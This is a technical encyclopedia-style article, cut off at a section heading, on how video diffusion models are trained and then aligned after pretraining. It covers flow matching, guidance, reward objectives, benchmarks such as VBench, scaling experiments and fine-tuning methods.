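# Post-training alignment of video generation models

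## How video models are trained, and what aligning them afterwards means

A video generation model is a neural network that produces a short clip from a written description, a still image or both. Developers build one in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to reproduce the distribution of a huge collection of videos, many from the web. Post-training is everything that later changes the model's behaviour without retraining it from scratch. Pretraining is by far the larger phase. For the open model described in *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), Kandinsky Lab used 20 million scenes for video pretraining, two expert-screened sets of 4,663 and 7,686 scenes for fine-tuning, and 2,984 clips for reinforcement learning.

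A second phase this small can matter because a pretrained model can already produce footage of almost anything but is still awkward to use. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (Xue, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual problems: results depend on how the user words the prompt; long clips become unstable; hands, lettering and fast motion come out wrong; and the model only partly follows instructions. Researchers call fixing these problems alignment. The word is broader here than in much of AI safety, since it covers taste and visual quality as well as harm. The reason pretraining leaves these problems lies in what it optimises.

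### From noise to a clip

Raw video is too bulky to model directly. An 81-frame clip at 1280×720 pixels holds about 224 million colour values. A separate network, the variational autoencoder, therefore compresses each video into a latent, and its decoder turns latents back into pixels. In *Wan* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's open model family of that name, the encoder shrinks a video fourfold in time and eightfold in height and width, and keeps 16 numbers at each remaining position. The 81 frames become 21 latent frames of 90 by 160 positions, or roughly 4.8 million numbers. Tencent's *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes sixteenfold compression in height and width, with 32 numbers per position. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Video Generation Models* that compression makes fine detail in time and precise control of motion harder to achieve in all later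 stages.

A diffusion transformer generates the video. It cuts the latent into small patches and treats them as tokens, much as a language model treats pieces of words. In Wan, the clip above becomes 75,600 tokens. Attention layers relate every token to every other, so the computation for a face in the last frame can draw on the same face in the first. The computation that attention requires grows with the square of the number of tokens, which is one reason video takes so much compute. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which enter each transformer block through another attention layer. Wan's developers froze the autoencoder and the text encoder and trained only the transformer, which is also the part that most post-training changes. Some video models are autoregressive and predict discrete video tokens one after another, but most of the post-training literature concerns diffusion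 models.

The training method in most current systems is flow matching. Take a latent $x_1$ from the training set, a sample of pure random noise $x_0$ of the same shape, and a time $t$ between 0 and 1. Mix the two in proportion:

$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0 .$$

As $t$ runs from 0 to 1, this point travels in a straight line from noise to video, and its velocity is constant:

$$v = \frac{dx_t}{dt} = x_1 - x_0 .$$

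The network $u_\theta$ receives the noisy sample $x_t$, the time and the prompt $c$, and has to predict that velocity. The loss is the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,x_1,\,c,\,t}\,\big\| u_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\|^2 .$$

Many different pairs of noise and video pass through the same noisy point $x_t$, so no network can predict the velocity correctly for every pair. The squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average velocity over all pairs that could have produced $x_t$ under that prompt. The method is useful because noise that follows this average velocity from $t=0$ to $t=1$ (some papers reverse these labels) ends up distributed like the training videos for the prompt. *MoGAN* (2025), a paper on motion quality, states the result in this form. Ideally, then, pretraining produces a model that samples from the distribution of its training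 data.

Generation starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps, each computing $x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Delta t\; u_\theta(x_t,t,c)$. Wan typically takes around 50 steps. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) says flow matching appeals over older diffusion recipes partly because its paths are nearly straight, so a solver can cover them in fewer steps.

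One more device intervenes at this point, classifier-free guidance. During training the developers withhold the caption from some of the examples (Kandinsky's settings give a probability of 0.1 in most stages), so that one network learns to predict velocities both with and without a prompt. At each sampling step the system computes both and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde u = u_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + \omega\,\big[\,u_\theta(x_t,t,c) - u_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\,\big].$$

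When the guidance scale $\omega$ is 1, this is the ordinary prediction. Above 1, the clip follows the prompt more closely but is usually less varied. *MirrorWorld* (2026), which builds on a Wan model to generate mirror reflections, applies the same guidance at every step, with a second set of conditions in place of the empty prompt. Because guidance takes two predictions per step, a 50-step clip requires about a hundred passes through the transformer. A method that learns from many generated clips has to repeat those passes for each one.

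### What a good fit leaves open

A pretrained model can disappoint because it fits its training data badly, or because it fits the data well but the data are not what the user wanted. Scaling (adding parameters, data and computation) should help with the first problem but would not obviously help with the second. Most familiar failures involve both problems, in different proportions.

Pretrained video models generate too little motion largely because of the data they are trained to match. Li and colleagues observe that these models tend to reproduce the "average" web video, including its motion blur, static scenes and careless framing. *Disen-Forcing* (2026) notes that pretraining sets usually contain a substantial share of static scenes, so static clips remain probable under the model's distribution. Li and colleagues also suggest that models favour small movements because these carry less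 risk of visible errors, but the flow-matching loss contains no term for visible errors, and the share of static scenes is a simpler explanation. Models do seem to fit their training data worst when there is a lot of motion. According to *DenseDPO* (2025), they do well on slow-motion clips, but their dynamic clips usually show artifacts.

Developers know about the share of static video and reduce it before training begins. Tencent removed static and low-motion scenes while filtering more than 10 million hours of raw video down to about 800 million clips. Alibaba kept interview-style footage, which is sharp but hardly moves, and sampled it less often. *Waver* (2025) discarded both static clips and clips with excessive motion, and calls the amount of motion in the training data critical for the motion in the output. These are already decisions about which videos people want, so the line between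 pretraining and post-training is less clear than the terms suggest.

Video models follow prompts less closely when their training captions lack detail. Alibaba's team found that the text accompanying web videos is often too simple to describe what happens in them, so they trained a separate model to write dense captions. Users' prompts are short and look nothing like these captions, so the system now rewrites prompts before generating videos from them.

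Apart from animation and special effects, training videos do not show a face turning into someone else's or a cup sinking through a table, so a model that fit them perfectly would mostly avoid such errors in identity and physics. But the loss averages squared error over millions of latent values, and a sunken cup occupies few of them, so it may add little to the loss. *MoGAN* shows that a lower loss need not mean better motion, using a single pair of results picked to make the point. The same model was run from two random seeds. One result had a training loss of about 0.36 and showed ghosting and jitter, while the other had a loss of about 0.39 and smooth, coherent motion. Errors in video also spread. *TeleBoost* (2026), a report on a complete post-training system, describes local artifacts and drifting identities that propagate through later frames.

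The loss does not account for safety. It weights harmful and harmless clips in the training set equally, so a model that fits the conditional distribution well will generate harmful clips when prompted for them, and a better fit, if anything, makes this problem worse.

### Implicit and explicit alignment

Li and colleagues define alignment as how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want of it at deployment. This means following intent, keeping scenes and identities consistent over time, respecting physical and causal constraints, and avoiding unsafe results. They divide alignment methods by how the alignment signal reaches the model.

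Implicit alignment shapes behaviour indirectly, by training the model to imitate selected videos or a teacher model's outputs. The training objective doesn't evaluate the quality of the model's own outputs. The simplest example is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the pretraining loss but replaces the large set of videos with a smaller, better one. Distillation, which trains a fast student model to match a slow teacher, is also implicit alignment. Explicit alignment optimises a signal of output quality, such as a human preference between two clips, a score from a reward model (a network that usually learns to predict such preferences), or a check on the physics.

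The distinction concerns the objective, since people's judgement enters in either case. Alibaba's team chose post-training videos with classifiers for visual and motion quality, but the classifiers judged the videos before training started, and the loss did not include their scores. Li and colleagues accordingly treat alignment as a spectrum along which methods differ in how directly, strongly and reliably they act. *TeleBoost* falls in the middle. Its fine-tuning stage still trains by imitation, using the ordinary diffusion loss, but it weights each sample by an automatic assessment of geometric stability, so that samples with distorted or collapsing space produce stronger corrections. Methods that steer generation without changing the model's weights, such as guidance, can fall on either side.

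### The explicit objective and its solution

Most explicit methods aim at some version of a single objective. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)$ for the distribution of videos that the model produces before alignment. A frozen copy, the reference model, preserves it. Let $\pi$ be the distribution of the model in training and $r(x,c)$ the reward for video $x$ under prompt $c$. The aim is to maximise

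$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(x,c)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the videos that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Without that price the best policy would be to produce the highest-scoring video every time, whatever flaw in the reward put it on top.

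The optimum has a closed form, and it takes only a few lines to find. With the prompt left out of the notation, put both terms under one sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\Big[r(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\Big] = -\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}} .$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution; it only fails to sum to one. Divide it by its sum, $Z=\sum_x \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, and call the result $\pi^*$. Then

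$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is largest exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best aligned model is therefore the reference model with each video's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

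Under this formula, two videos with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference, and lowering it concentrates probability on the videos with the highest reward. A video that the reference model never produces has probability zero, whatever its reward. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. The last term is the same for any two videos of one prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse videos, relies on this cancellation.

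Classifier-free guidance also takes this form. At each noise level, the guided velocity corresponds to the model's ordinary distribution for the prompt, reweighted by how likely the prompt is given the clip, with $1/(\omega-1)$ in place of $\beta$. The finished clips follow such a reweighting only roughly, because the correspondence holds at each noise level separately.

In practice, training only approximates the optimum. The probability of a finished video generally cannot be computed for a diffusion model, so methods use the sequence of denoising steps or a substitute loss instead, as Li and colleagues describe. Some systems also drop the KL penalty. Xue and colleagues train their video generator without it and rely on clipping, which limits how much each update can change the model. How far the model moves from its starting point then depends on the length of training and the size of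 the steps, because there is no penalty for moving away from a reference distribution.

### An example in numbers

Suppose a pretrained model, asked for a person dancing, makes nearly still clips 80% of the time and lively ones 20% of the time, because its training data had those proportions. These figures are invented to help compare the routes.

A larger model trained on the same data keeps the same training target, which is the distribution of clips in that data. If 20% of the clips are lively, the larger model should render lively clips more faithfully, with fewer broken limbs, but still produce them one time in five. Fine-tuning on a selected set in which 60% of clips are lively changes the target, so the same loss pulls the share of lively clips the model produces towards 60%. How close it gets depends on how long training runs.

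For the explicit route, give every lively clip a reward of 1 and every still one a reward of 0. The lively share at the optimum is

$$\frac{0.2\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.2\,e^{1/\beta}+0.8}.$$

At $\beta=1$ the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2.72 and the share comes to 40%. At $\beta=0.25$ the factor is 54.6 and the share is 93%.

| Procedure | Nearly still | Lively |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 80% | 20% |
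| Larger pretraining run on the same data | 80% | 20%, better rendered |
| SFT on a set with 60% lively clips | towards 40% | towards 60% |
| Reward for lively clips, β = 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Reward for lively clips, β = 0.25 | 7% | 93% |

A reward can thus push the share well past anything in the data, which imitating a fixed set cannot do. It is less effective when the behaviour is rare to begin with. If the reference model made a lively clip once in 10,000 attempts, the same reward at $\beta=0.25$ would raise the share to only about half a percent, and a method that learns from the model's own samples would hardly ever generate one to reinforce. Fine-tuning on selected videos avoids this problem because those videos come from outside the model.

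Training on a reward also improves only what the reward measures. If half of the lively clips contain a distorted limb and none of the still ones do, a reward for liveliness scores distorted and undistorted lively clips equally. Their ratio therefore stays one to one, and at $\beta=0.25$ distorted clips rise from 10% of the model's output to about 47%. If the reward is instead 1 for any clip without distortions, the lively share falls from 20% to about 15% at $\beta=1$ and to 11% at $\beta=0.25$. Motion decreases even though the reward doesn't penalise it directly, because only lively clips contain distortions. *DenseDPO* describes roughly this situation in real models.

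### VBench and dynamic degree

Many results in this field are scores on VBench, a benchmark that Huang, He and colleagues (2023) introduced because a single number for video quality was too coarse. It has 16 dimensions, each with around 100 prompts and its own automatic measure. Seven concern the video alone: consistency of the subject, consistency of the background, flicker, smoothness of motion, amount of motion, aesthetic quality and imaging quality. The other nine measure how well the video matches the prompt, for instance whether the right objects appear in the right colours and positions.

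Dynamic degree, the percentage of clips that are not static, needs the most care. For each clip, a network estimates optical flow, meaning how far each point moves between consecutive frames. VBench averages the largest 5% of these movements, so that a small moving object still counts, and uses the average to classify the clip as static or not. The model in the example above would start with a score of about 20. The score measures only whether there is motion, not its quality, so a clip of a dancer with a distorted limb still counts in full.

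Huang and colleagues added dynamic degree because a frozen video scores well on the other four temporal dimensions. In their first results, LaVie, an early open model, scored 97.5% on background consistency but only 49.7% on dynamic degree, while VideoCrafter, another early open model, scored 92.9% and 89.7%. They suspected that LaVie's consistency came partly from relatively static scenes.

VBench scores agreed closely with human preferences on every dimension, but the comparison covered four models, none of them trained to raise a VBench score. It is therefore weak evidence that the scores would match human preferences for a model trained to raise them. The original benchmark also did not assess safety. *VBench++* (2024) later added measures of trustworthiness and a running leaderboard.

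Papers often report a Total Score that combines all 16 dimensions. In *Dynamic-in-Few-Step* (2026), two versions of an accelerated Wan model score 83.62 and 83.64. Models with such close totals may still differ in how well they generate motion, because gains in consistency can offset a loss in dynamic degree.

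## From 2022: what larger pretraining runs improve and what they leave wrong

Diffusion models for video appeared in 2022, and the early ones used a convolutional network called a U-Net. Developers then moved to transformers, which are easier to enlarge. Early video diffusion transformers had around 700 million parameters. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) notes that Movie Gen, which Meta presented in 2024, had 30 billion and took 6,144 H100 GPUs to train. If growth like this kept removing errors, post-training would be needed only until a larger model was available.

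### The case for scale

The best-known argument for that view is OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators*, released with its video model Sora in February 2024. It presents scaling as "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". As evidence, it compares clips generated from the same inputs and random seeds at successive points in training, which improved markedly as compute increased. It also lists abilities that nobody had built in. Scenes kept their three-dimensional structure while the camera moved, and people and objects often reappeared correctly after leaving the frame. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man eating a burger could leave bite marks. OpenAI called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale".

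The prediction that further scaling would remove Sora's errors went beyond the evidence. OpenAI published no model size, data volume or compute figure, and it credited two of Sora's improvements to how it prepared the data. Training on videos in their original aspect ratio gave better framing than training on square crops, and detailed machine-written captions made the model follow prompts more closely. OpenAI also admitted that Sora got basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering, and that food did not always change when someone ate it.

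### What scaling laws measure

Yin and colleagues put part of that forecast into a formula. They trained video diffusion transformers of 17 to 260 million parameters and fitted the loss on held-out videos as a function of the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $T$:

$$L(T,N) = \left(\frac{T_c}{T}\right)^{0.2917} + \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.3188} + 0.4856 ,$$

where $T_c$ and $N_c$ are fitted constants. Making the model ten times larger cuts the second term roughly in half, and ten times more data does about the same to the first. The next halving takes another factor of ten. The formula held up well beyond the models used to fit it: it predicted the loss of a 1.07-billion-parameter model to within 0.03%. It also helps developers divide a budget. The best model size grows with compute to the power 0.41, so a tenfold budget calls for a model about 2.6 times as large,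 and the rest of the money should go into training on more tokens.

The constant 0.4856 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It remains because even a perfect model cannot tell which clip a noisy sample came from, so it does not indicate bad videos. The errors viewers would notice are somewhere in the other two terms, but the formula doesn't show where. Yin and colleagues measured only the loss, which they considered an effective proxy for quality, because video generation lacks a standard quality measure.

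In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that proxy on a task with exact answers. Their models had to animate a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube through nine prescribed moves, with a fixed camera showing three of its six faces. Stickers leave view and return elsewhere, so the model has to keep track of colours it cannot see. The team trained models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch. Loss fell along an approximate power law, and within each model size a lower loss generally went with more correct cubes. Across sizes, however, loss was a poor guide to accuracy. After 1.5 million training videos, the 1-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the 70-million-parameter one, but it showed every visible sticker correctly after only 3.67% of moves, against 41.00% for the smaller model. With much more training, the larger model reached 83.7%.

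### Where the training data end

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, first released in 2024, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether scaling teaches a model physics. They used a two-dimensional simulator, so they knew the correct outcome of every clip and controlled exactly what the model had seen.

The basic experiment had three scenarios: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls in a perfectly elastic collision, and a ball thrown sideways that falls under gravity. Kang and colleagues trained diffusion transformers of 22.5, 89.5 and 310 million parameters on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos per scenario. Each model received three frames, enough to infer the speeds, and generated the rest. They measured error as the average difference between the balls' velocities in the generated clip and in the simulator.

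When the test clips used speeds and sizes from the training range, scaling reduced the error for constant motion from 0.022, with the smallest model and dataset, to 0.012 with the largest. Measuring velocities in the simulator's own videos already gives an error of 0.010, so there was little left to improve. With speeds and sizes outside the range, the largest of these models had an error of 0.427, about 35 times as high. More data did not reliably help. As the middle-sized model's dataset grew, its error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. Using a 456-million-parameter model did not reduce the error either.

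Most real prompts fall between these cases, because they combine familiar things in unfamiliar ways. To test such combinations, Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which objects fall and collide. They chose four of eight object types for each scene, which gives 70 combinations, and kept ten of those combinations out of training. Human judges then marked clips that broke the laws of physics.

| Model | Combinations in training | Abnormal clips, seen combinations | Abnormal clips, new combinations |
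|---|---|---|---|
| 456M parameters | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456M parameters | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456M parameters | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5M parameters | 60 | 3% | 24% |

The number of videos rose from 0.6 million to 6 million as the number of combinations increased, so the table can't fully separate the effect of variety from that of volume. Kang and colleagues attribute the gain to variety. The last two rows are a cleaner comparison because both models were trained on the same data. The larger model made less than half as many errors on new combinations.

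Further experiments suggest why extrapolation failed. One model was trained only on fast balls, some moving left and some right. Given a slow ball moving right, it sometimes reversed the ball's direction, apparently because the closest training example was a fast ball moving left. Another model was trained on red balls and blue squares. Given a blue ball, it turned the ball into a square right after the given frames, and the same kind of switch occurred in all 1,400 tests. Kang and colleagues describe this as imitating similar cases instead of applying a rule. Gaps inside the training range hurt predictions much less, especially when the gaps were narrow.

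These results come from small models and very simple scenes, so they don't prove that a much larger model would fail in the same way. A web-scale dataset also leaves far fewer situations outside its range. But the results do suggest that a good part of the improvement people credit to scale comes from training data that covers more situations.

### How the newer models score

Physics-IQ, the benchmark introduced in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (2026), compares generated clips with films of 66 real experiments. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues revised it in *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) so that a score of 100% means a generated clip matches the recording as closely as a second take of the same experiment does. In a September 2026 comparison of 17 models, the model presented in *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) scored highest at 45.5%, 2.8 points ahead of Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super.

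Some apparent physics errors were caused by the prompts. Rädsch and colleagues found unclear prompts for 69 of the benchmark's 198 test videos, including some that described the wrong event. They rewrote these and put all prompts into the format that each model's developer recommends. Five of the six models then did better, and Wan 2.2 did worse. Sora 2 gained the most, largely because it stopped moving the camera when it shouldn't. Together, the new prompts, a cleaner reference set and a new scoring formula changed the ranking considerably, with a rank correlation of 0.46 between old and new, so a lead of a few points on such a test means little.

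*Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) separates the two kinds of error with automated questions about each clip. Sora 2 scored 0.95 for showing the right objects, 0.75 for the right actions and 0.69 for physics; Google's Veo 3 scored 0.98, 0.78 and 0.68. Both scored well above the open models Wan 2.1 and Cosmos-14B. Showing the requested objects is thus close to solved for the two strongest models, though their developers don't disclose enough to tell how much of that is due to size.

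Physical errors can also be invisible until a clip contains something to compare. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, therefore put two objects in each scene. Two blocks of different mass that slide down identical ramps, for example, should arrive together. If their times are $t_1$ and $t_2$, the score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{|t_1 - t_2|}{t_1 + t_2},$$

so a score of 0.71 corresponds to one block taking about 1.8 times as long as the other. Most of the other tests compare ratios in the same way, while those for projectiles and momentum only check which object travels farther. Six generators all scored around 0.8 on VBench, but none exceeded 0.42 here. Two model families appear in two sizes:

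| Test | Wan2.2 5B | Wan2.2 14B | Cosmos-2.5 2B | Cosmos-2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing | 0.158 | 0.504 | 0.272 | 0.179 |
| Free fall | 0.220 | 0.540 | 0.378 | 0.365 |
| Friction | 0.307 | 0.709 | 0.078 | 0.319 |
| Rotational inertia | 0.470 | 0.729 | 0.044 | 0.171 |
| Projectiles | 0.009 | 0.231 | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| Momentum | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.074 | 0.015 |
| Springs | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.130 | 0.147 |
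| Pendulums | 0.346 | 0.519 | 0.205 | 0.380 |
| Overall | 0.205 | 0.419 | 0.148 | 0.199 |

In Thozhiyoor and colleagues' evaluation of physical consistency, the larger Wan model has twice the overall score of the smaller one and does better on seven of eight tests. Their conclusion that a larger network does not improve physical consistency is therefore too strong. But the gains are uneven, momentum scores stay near zero at every size, and the Cosmos family gained much less from a larger increase in size. Released models of one family can also differ in more than size, so even the Wan result isn't a controlled test of scale.

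Other 2026 benchmarks show the same gap between visual quality and physical plausibility. In *CRONOS* (2026), Wan2.2 had the most stable backgrounds on clips of falling objects, yet it failed the physical plausibility threshold, which only Cosmos3-Super and MiniMax-H3 passed. In *PVBench* (2026), which includes newer systems such as Seedance 2.5, some of the models that lead on visual quality rank lower on physics.

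### Three reasons why an error can persist

An error may survive a large pretraining run because the network is too small, because the data lack the necessary information, or because the objective barely penalises it. Each cause would need a different remedy.

If capacity is the problem, a larger network trained on the same data should make fewer errors. The best evidence that scale can fix errors in this way comes from Kang and colleagues, who found that the share of abnormal clips fell from 24% to 10% when only the model changed. Post-training can do little about a lack of capacity because it usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, although it can specialise a model in a narrower range of videos.

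Missing data explain the failures Kang and colleagues found outside the training range, where a larger model didn't help. Li and colleagues similarly write that web videos rarely capture fine-grained physical constraints. Almost all real footage obeys physics, but it lacks some of the information a model needs to learn those constraints. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* points out that a model trained only on video can't intervene and see what changes, as a child with a toy can, which makes it very hard to tell causes from correlations. Captions also often leave out the physical event. The *StrucPhysVideo* team selected clips with complete interactions and described contact, deformation and changes of state in the captions. Physics-focused captions also helped when the team tried them with other models.

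Fine-tuning can add videos that the pretraining data lacked. Rewards are a better fit when the model already shows a behaviour but does so too often or too rarely, for example if a dancer stays still in 80% of clips.

The cube experiment gives the clearest evidence for the third explanation. A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned to predict the sticker colours directly, and after 20 moves it predicted all the visible ones correctly in 94% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the version. Tracking the cube therefore takes little capacity. Guo and colleagues then added a penalty for wrong sticker colours to the loss of a 20-million-parameter video model and fed its colour predictions back into generation. With the same training videos, its accuracy rose from 31.1% to 67.3%. A 550-million-parameter model without the penalty reached 67.1%, using about 30 times the compute. The labels included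 hidden stickers, so the 20-million-parameter model also got some information that the videos don't show directly.

Both routes reached the same accuracy, so whether to attribute the error to capacity or to the objective is partly a choice about which route takes fewer resources. Explicit alignment is the form of post-training that changes the objective, and it needs a signal that detects the error. Such a signal is hard to get for physics. Thozhiyoor and colleagues asked four vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video, whether a clip violated the expected relation. The best model was right 66% of the time, and the others were close to guessing. Later methods compute some of these signals from physics instead.

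### A small adapted model against a larger one

The cube models were trained from scratch. For their comparison in *PhysVid*, Pathak, Arani and colleagues (2026) started from a pretrained model, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, and continued training it on about 53,000 five-second clips of physical phenomena. They divided each clip into seven pieces, and a vision-language model described the motion, changes of shape and optical effects in each. New attention layers connected each piece with its description and brought the model to 1.7 billion parameters. The training loss was still flow matching, so this is implicit alignment.

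Pathak and colleagues report that their adapted model produces more realistic physics than the unadapted Wan-14B, which is about eight times as large, on prompts from VideoPhy, a test of physical common sense. The improvement over their baseline generators was about 33% on VideoPhy and at most about 8% on the newer VideoPhy2. During generation, a language model writes a physical description for each piece of the clip, plus a description of the same scene breaking the laws of physics, and guidance steers the video away from the second description. Some of the advantage over Wan-14B may come from this help rather than from the training.

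## From 2023: fine-tuning on selected videos

Pathak and colleagues changed their model mainly by training it further on different videos, and supervised fine-tuning in general works this way. Suppose developers keep a clip $x$ from a large pool with probability $s(x)$. The clips they keep for a prompt $c$ then follow the distribution

$$p_{\text{sel}}(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p_{\text{pool}}(x\mid c)\,s(x),$$

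and a model that fitted those clips perfectly would sample from $p_{\text{sel}}$. The loss itself contains no trace of $s$, which is why so much of the work in this stage is choosing and captioning clips.

### How two developers chose their clips

In *Stable Video Diffusion* (2023), Blattmann, Dockhorn and colleagues at Stability AI treated fine-tuning on high-quality clips as a separate stage of video training. Image generators already had such a stage, but earlier video researchers had paid little attention to data selection. The team started with 580 million captioned clips, or 212 years of footage.

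They chose their filter thresholds by comparing models trained on the filtered data. From a random sample of 9.8 million clips, they removed the worst 12.5%, 25% or 50% by a single measure, such as motion, aesthetic score or the area covered by text. They trained a model on each version and asked annotators which model's videos they preferred. The chosen thresholds reduced the full collection to 152 million clips for pretraining. The motion threshold removed the most static 25% of clips, even though the model trained without a motion filter ranked higher overall. That model had won mainly on prompt following, and the team cared more about visual quality for this filter.

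The fine-tuning set for the released models had about 1 million clips with plenty of object motion, steady cameras and well-matched captions. Training ran for 50,000 steps of 768 clips, so each clip was used about 38 times. The resolution rose from 320×576 to 576×1024 pixels. The models still sometimes produced too little motion, which Blattmann and colleagues list as a limitation.

A smaller experiment compared three models fine-tuned on the same 250,000 clips. One started from an image generator with no video pretraining, one from a model pretrained on 50 million unfiltered clips, and one from a model pretrained on 50 million filtered clips. Annotators ranked the model pretrained on filtered clips highest and the one without video pretraining lowest, after both 10,000 and 50,000 fine-tuning steps. Fine-tuning on good clips therefore didn't make up for weaker pretraining. But all three models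 were fine-tuned, so the experiment doesn't measure how much fine-tuning adds.

For *Movie Gen* (2024), Meta first used strict automatic filters to narrow its videos to a few million candidates. Some subjects dominated these, so the team searched for clips that matched a list of 600 human actions and expressions, or that resembled a few attractive examples of each. This left few enough clips for people to check every one. Annotators looked for qualities that filters detect unreliably, such as angled lighting, vivid but not oversaturated colours and a lack of clutter, and cut each video to its most compelling stretch. They also corrected the machine-written captions and made sure they described camera movement, facial expressions and lighting.

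The fine-tuned models had different strengths in motion, consistency and camera control, depending on the version of this set, the training settings and the pretrained checkpoint. The team averaged the weights of several of these models to get the final one.

Human raters then compared videos from the fine-tuned and pretrained models. The table shows net win rates, the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. The other two rows compare later checkpoints of the pretraining run with earlier ones.

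| Comparison | Overall quality | Consistency | Amount of motion | Natural motion | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned against pretrained | 34.65 | 8.14 | 18.38 | 10.5 | 9.97 |
| Pretraining step 15,600 against 10,200 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 4.67 | 7.66 | 5.67 |
| Pretraining step 59,000 against 54,000 | 6.33 | −1.33 | 8.34 | 3.0 | 8.0 |

If there were no ties, a net win rate of 34.65 would mean about 67 wins in 100 comparisons. Fine-tuning improved overall quality more than either stretch of pretraining in the table, even though it ran on 512 GPUs and they used 6,144 and 4,096. This is good evidence that a small set of selected videos can matter a great deal once pretraining is nearly done, but the fine-tuned model depended on all of that pretraining.

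Of the specific qualities, the amount of motion rose most, as expected from a set without static clips. Like dynamic degree, this measure counts distorted motion the same as realistic motion. The gain in consistency is the least certain, since it is only about twice the standard deviation Meta found when it repeated the same kind of rating four times. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the clips from that of the captions or the averaging.

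### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, and with few clips it invites overfitting. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and trains only a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k}.$$

For an input $h$, the product $Ah$ contains $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns them into a correction along at most $r$ directions. Movie Gen's transformer has a width of 6,144, and a 6,144 by 6,144 matrix has 37.7 million entries. With $r=16$, the adapter for that matrix has about 197,000. The loss function stays the same. Developers usually start $B$ at zero so that training begins at the pretrained model. Removing the adapter restores that model.

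Blattmann and colleagues trained three adapters of rank 16 to control the camera, each for 5,000 steps. One was trained on clips in which the camera moved horizontally, one on clips in which it zoomed, and one on clips in which it stayed still. Switching adapters gives different camera movements from the same starting image.

### Forgetting, and motion that changes faces

A model fine-tuned on a narrow set can get better at that kind of video and worse at others. Li and colleagues describe this as catastrophic forgetting, in which the model follows general prompts less well or loses some of what it had learned about motion. The same weights produce every kind of video, but the loss is computed only on the new clips, so it doesn't penalise changes that make other videos worse. LoRA helps by limiting the directions in which a layer's output can change, but forgetting can still occur because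 LoRA doesn't limit how far the output moves in those directions. Developers also use low learning rates and few passes over the data, or add a loss term to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

Motion and identity interfere with each other for a similar reason. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on twenty clips of one dancer to learn a new dance. The squared error covers every value in the latent and has no separate term for movement, so reproducing her face and clothes lowers the loss just as reproducing her steps does. When the model then generates other people doing the dance, they may look like her. Training on many different dancers should reduce this problem, but an attention layer that moves limbs from frame to frame also helps keep the face consistent, so changing how it handles one can disrupt the other.

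Some architectures make it easier to separate a video's appearance from its motion. Stable Video Diffusion has layers that work within each frame and layers that connect frames, and its camera adapters change only the attention layers that connect frames. Blattmann and colleagues also gave the two kinds of layers different prompts. When they kept the prompt for the within-frame layers, which described flowers in front of a mountainside, and changed the other prompt from "panning" to "zooming", the scene stayed similar but the camera moved differently.

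In a transformer like Wan's, every token attends to every other across space and time, so there is no such built-in division. Li and colleagues describe one workaround, DualReal, which alternates between training for identity and training for motion. A controller then adjusts how the two combine at different denoising steps and depths of the transformer.

### What imitation leaves out

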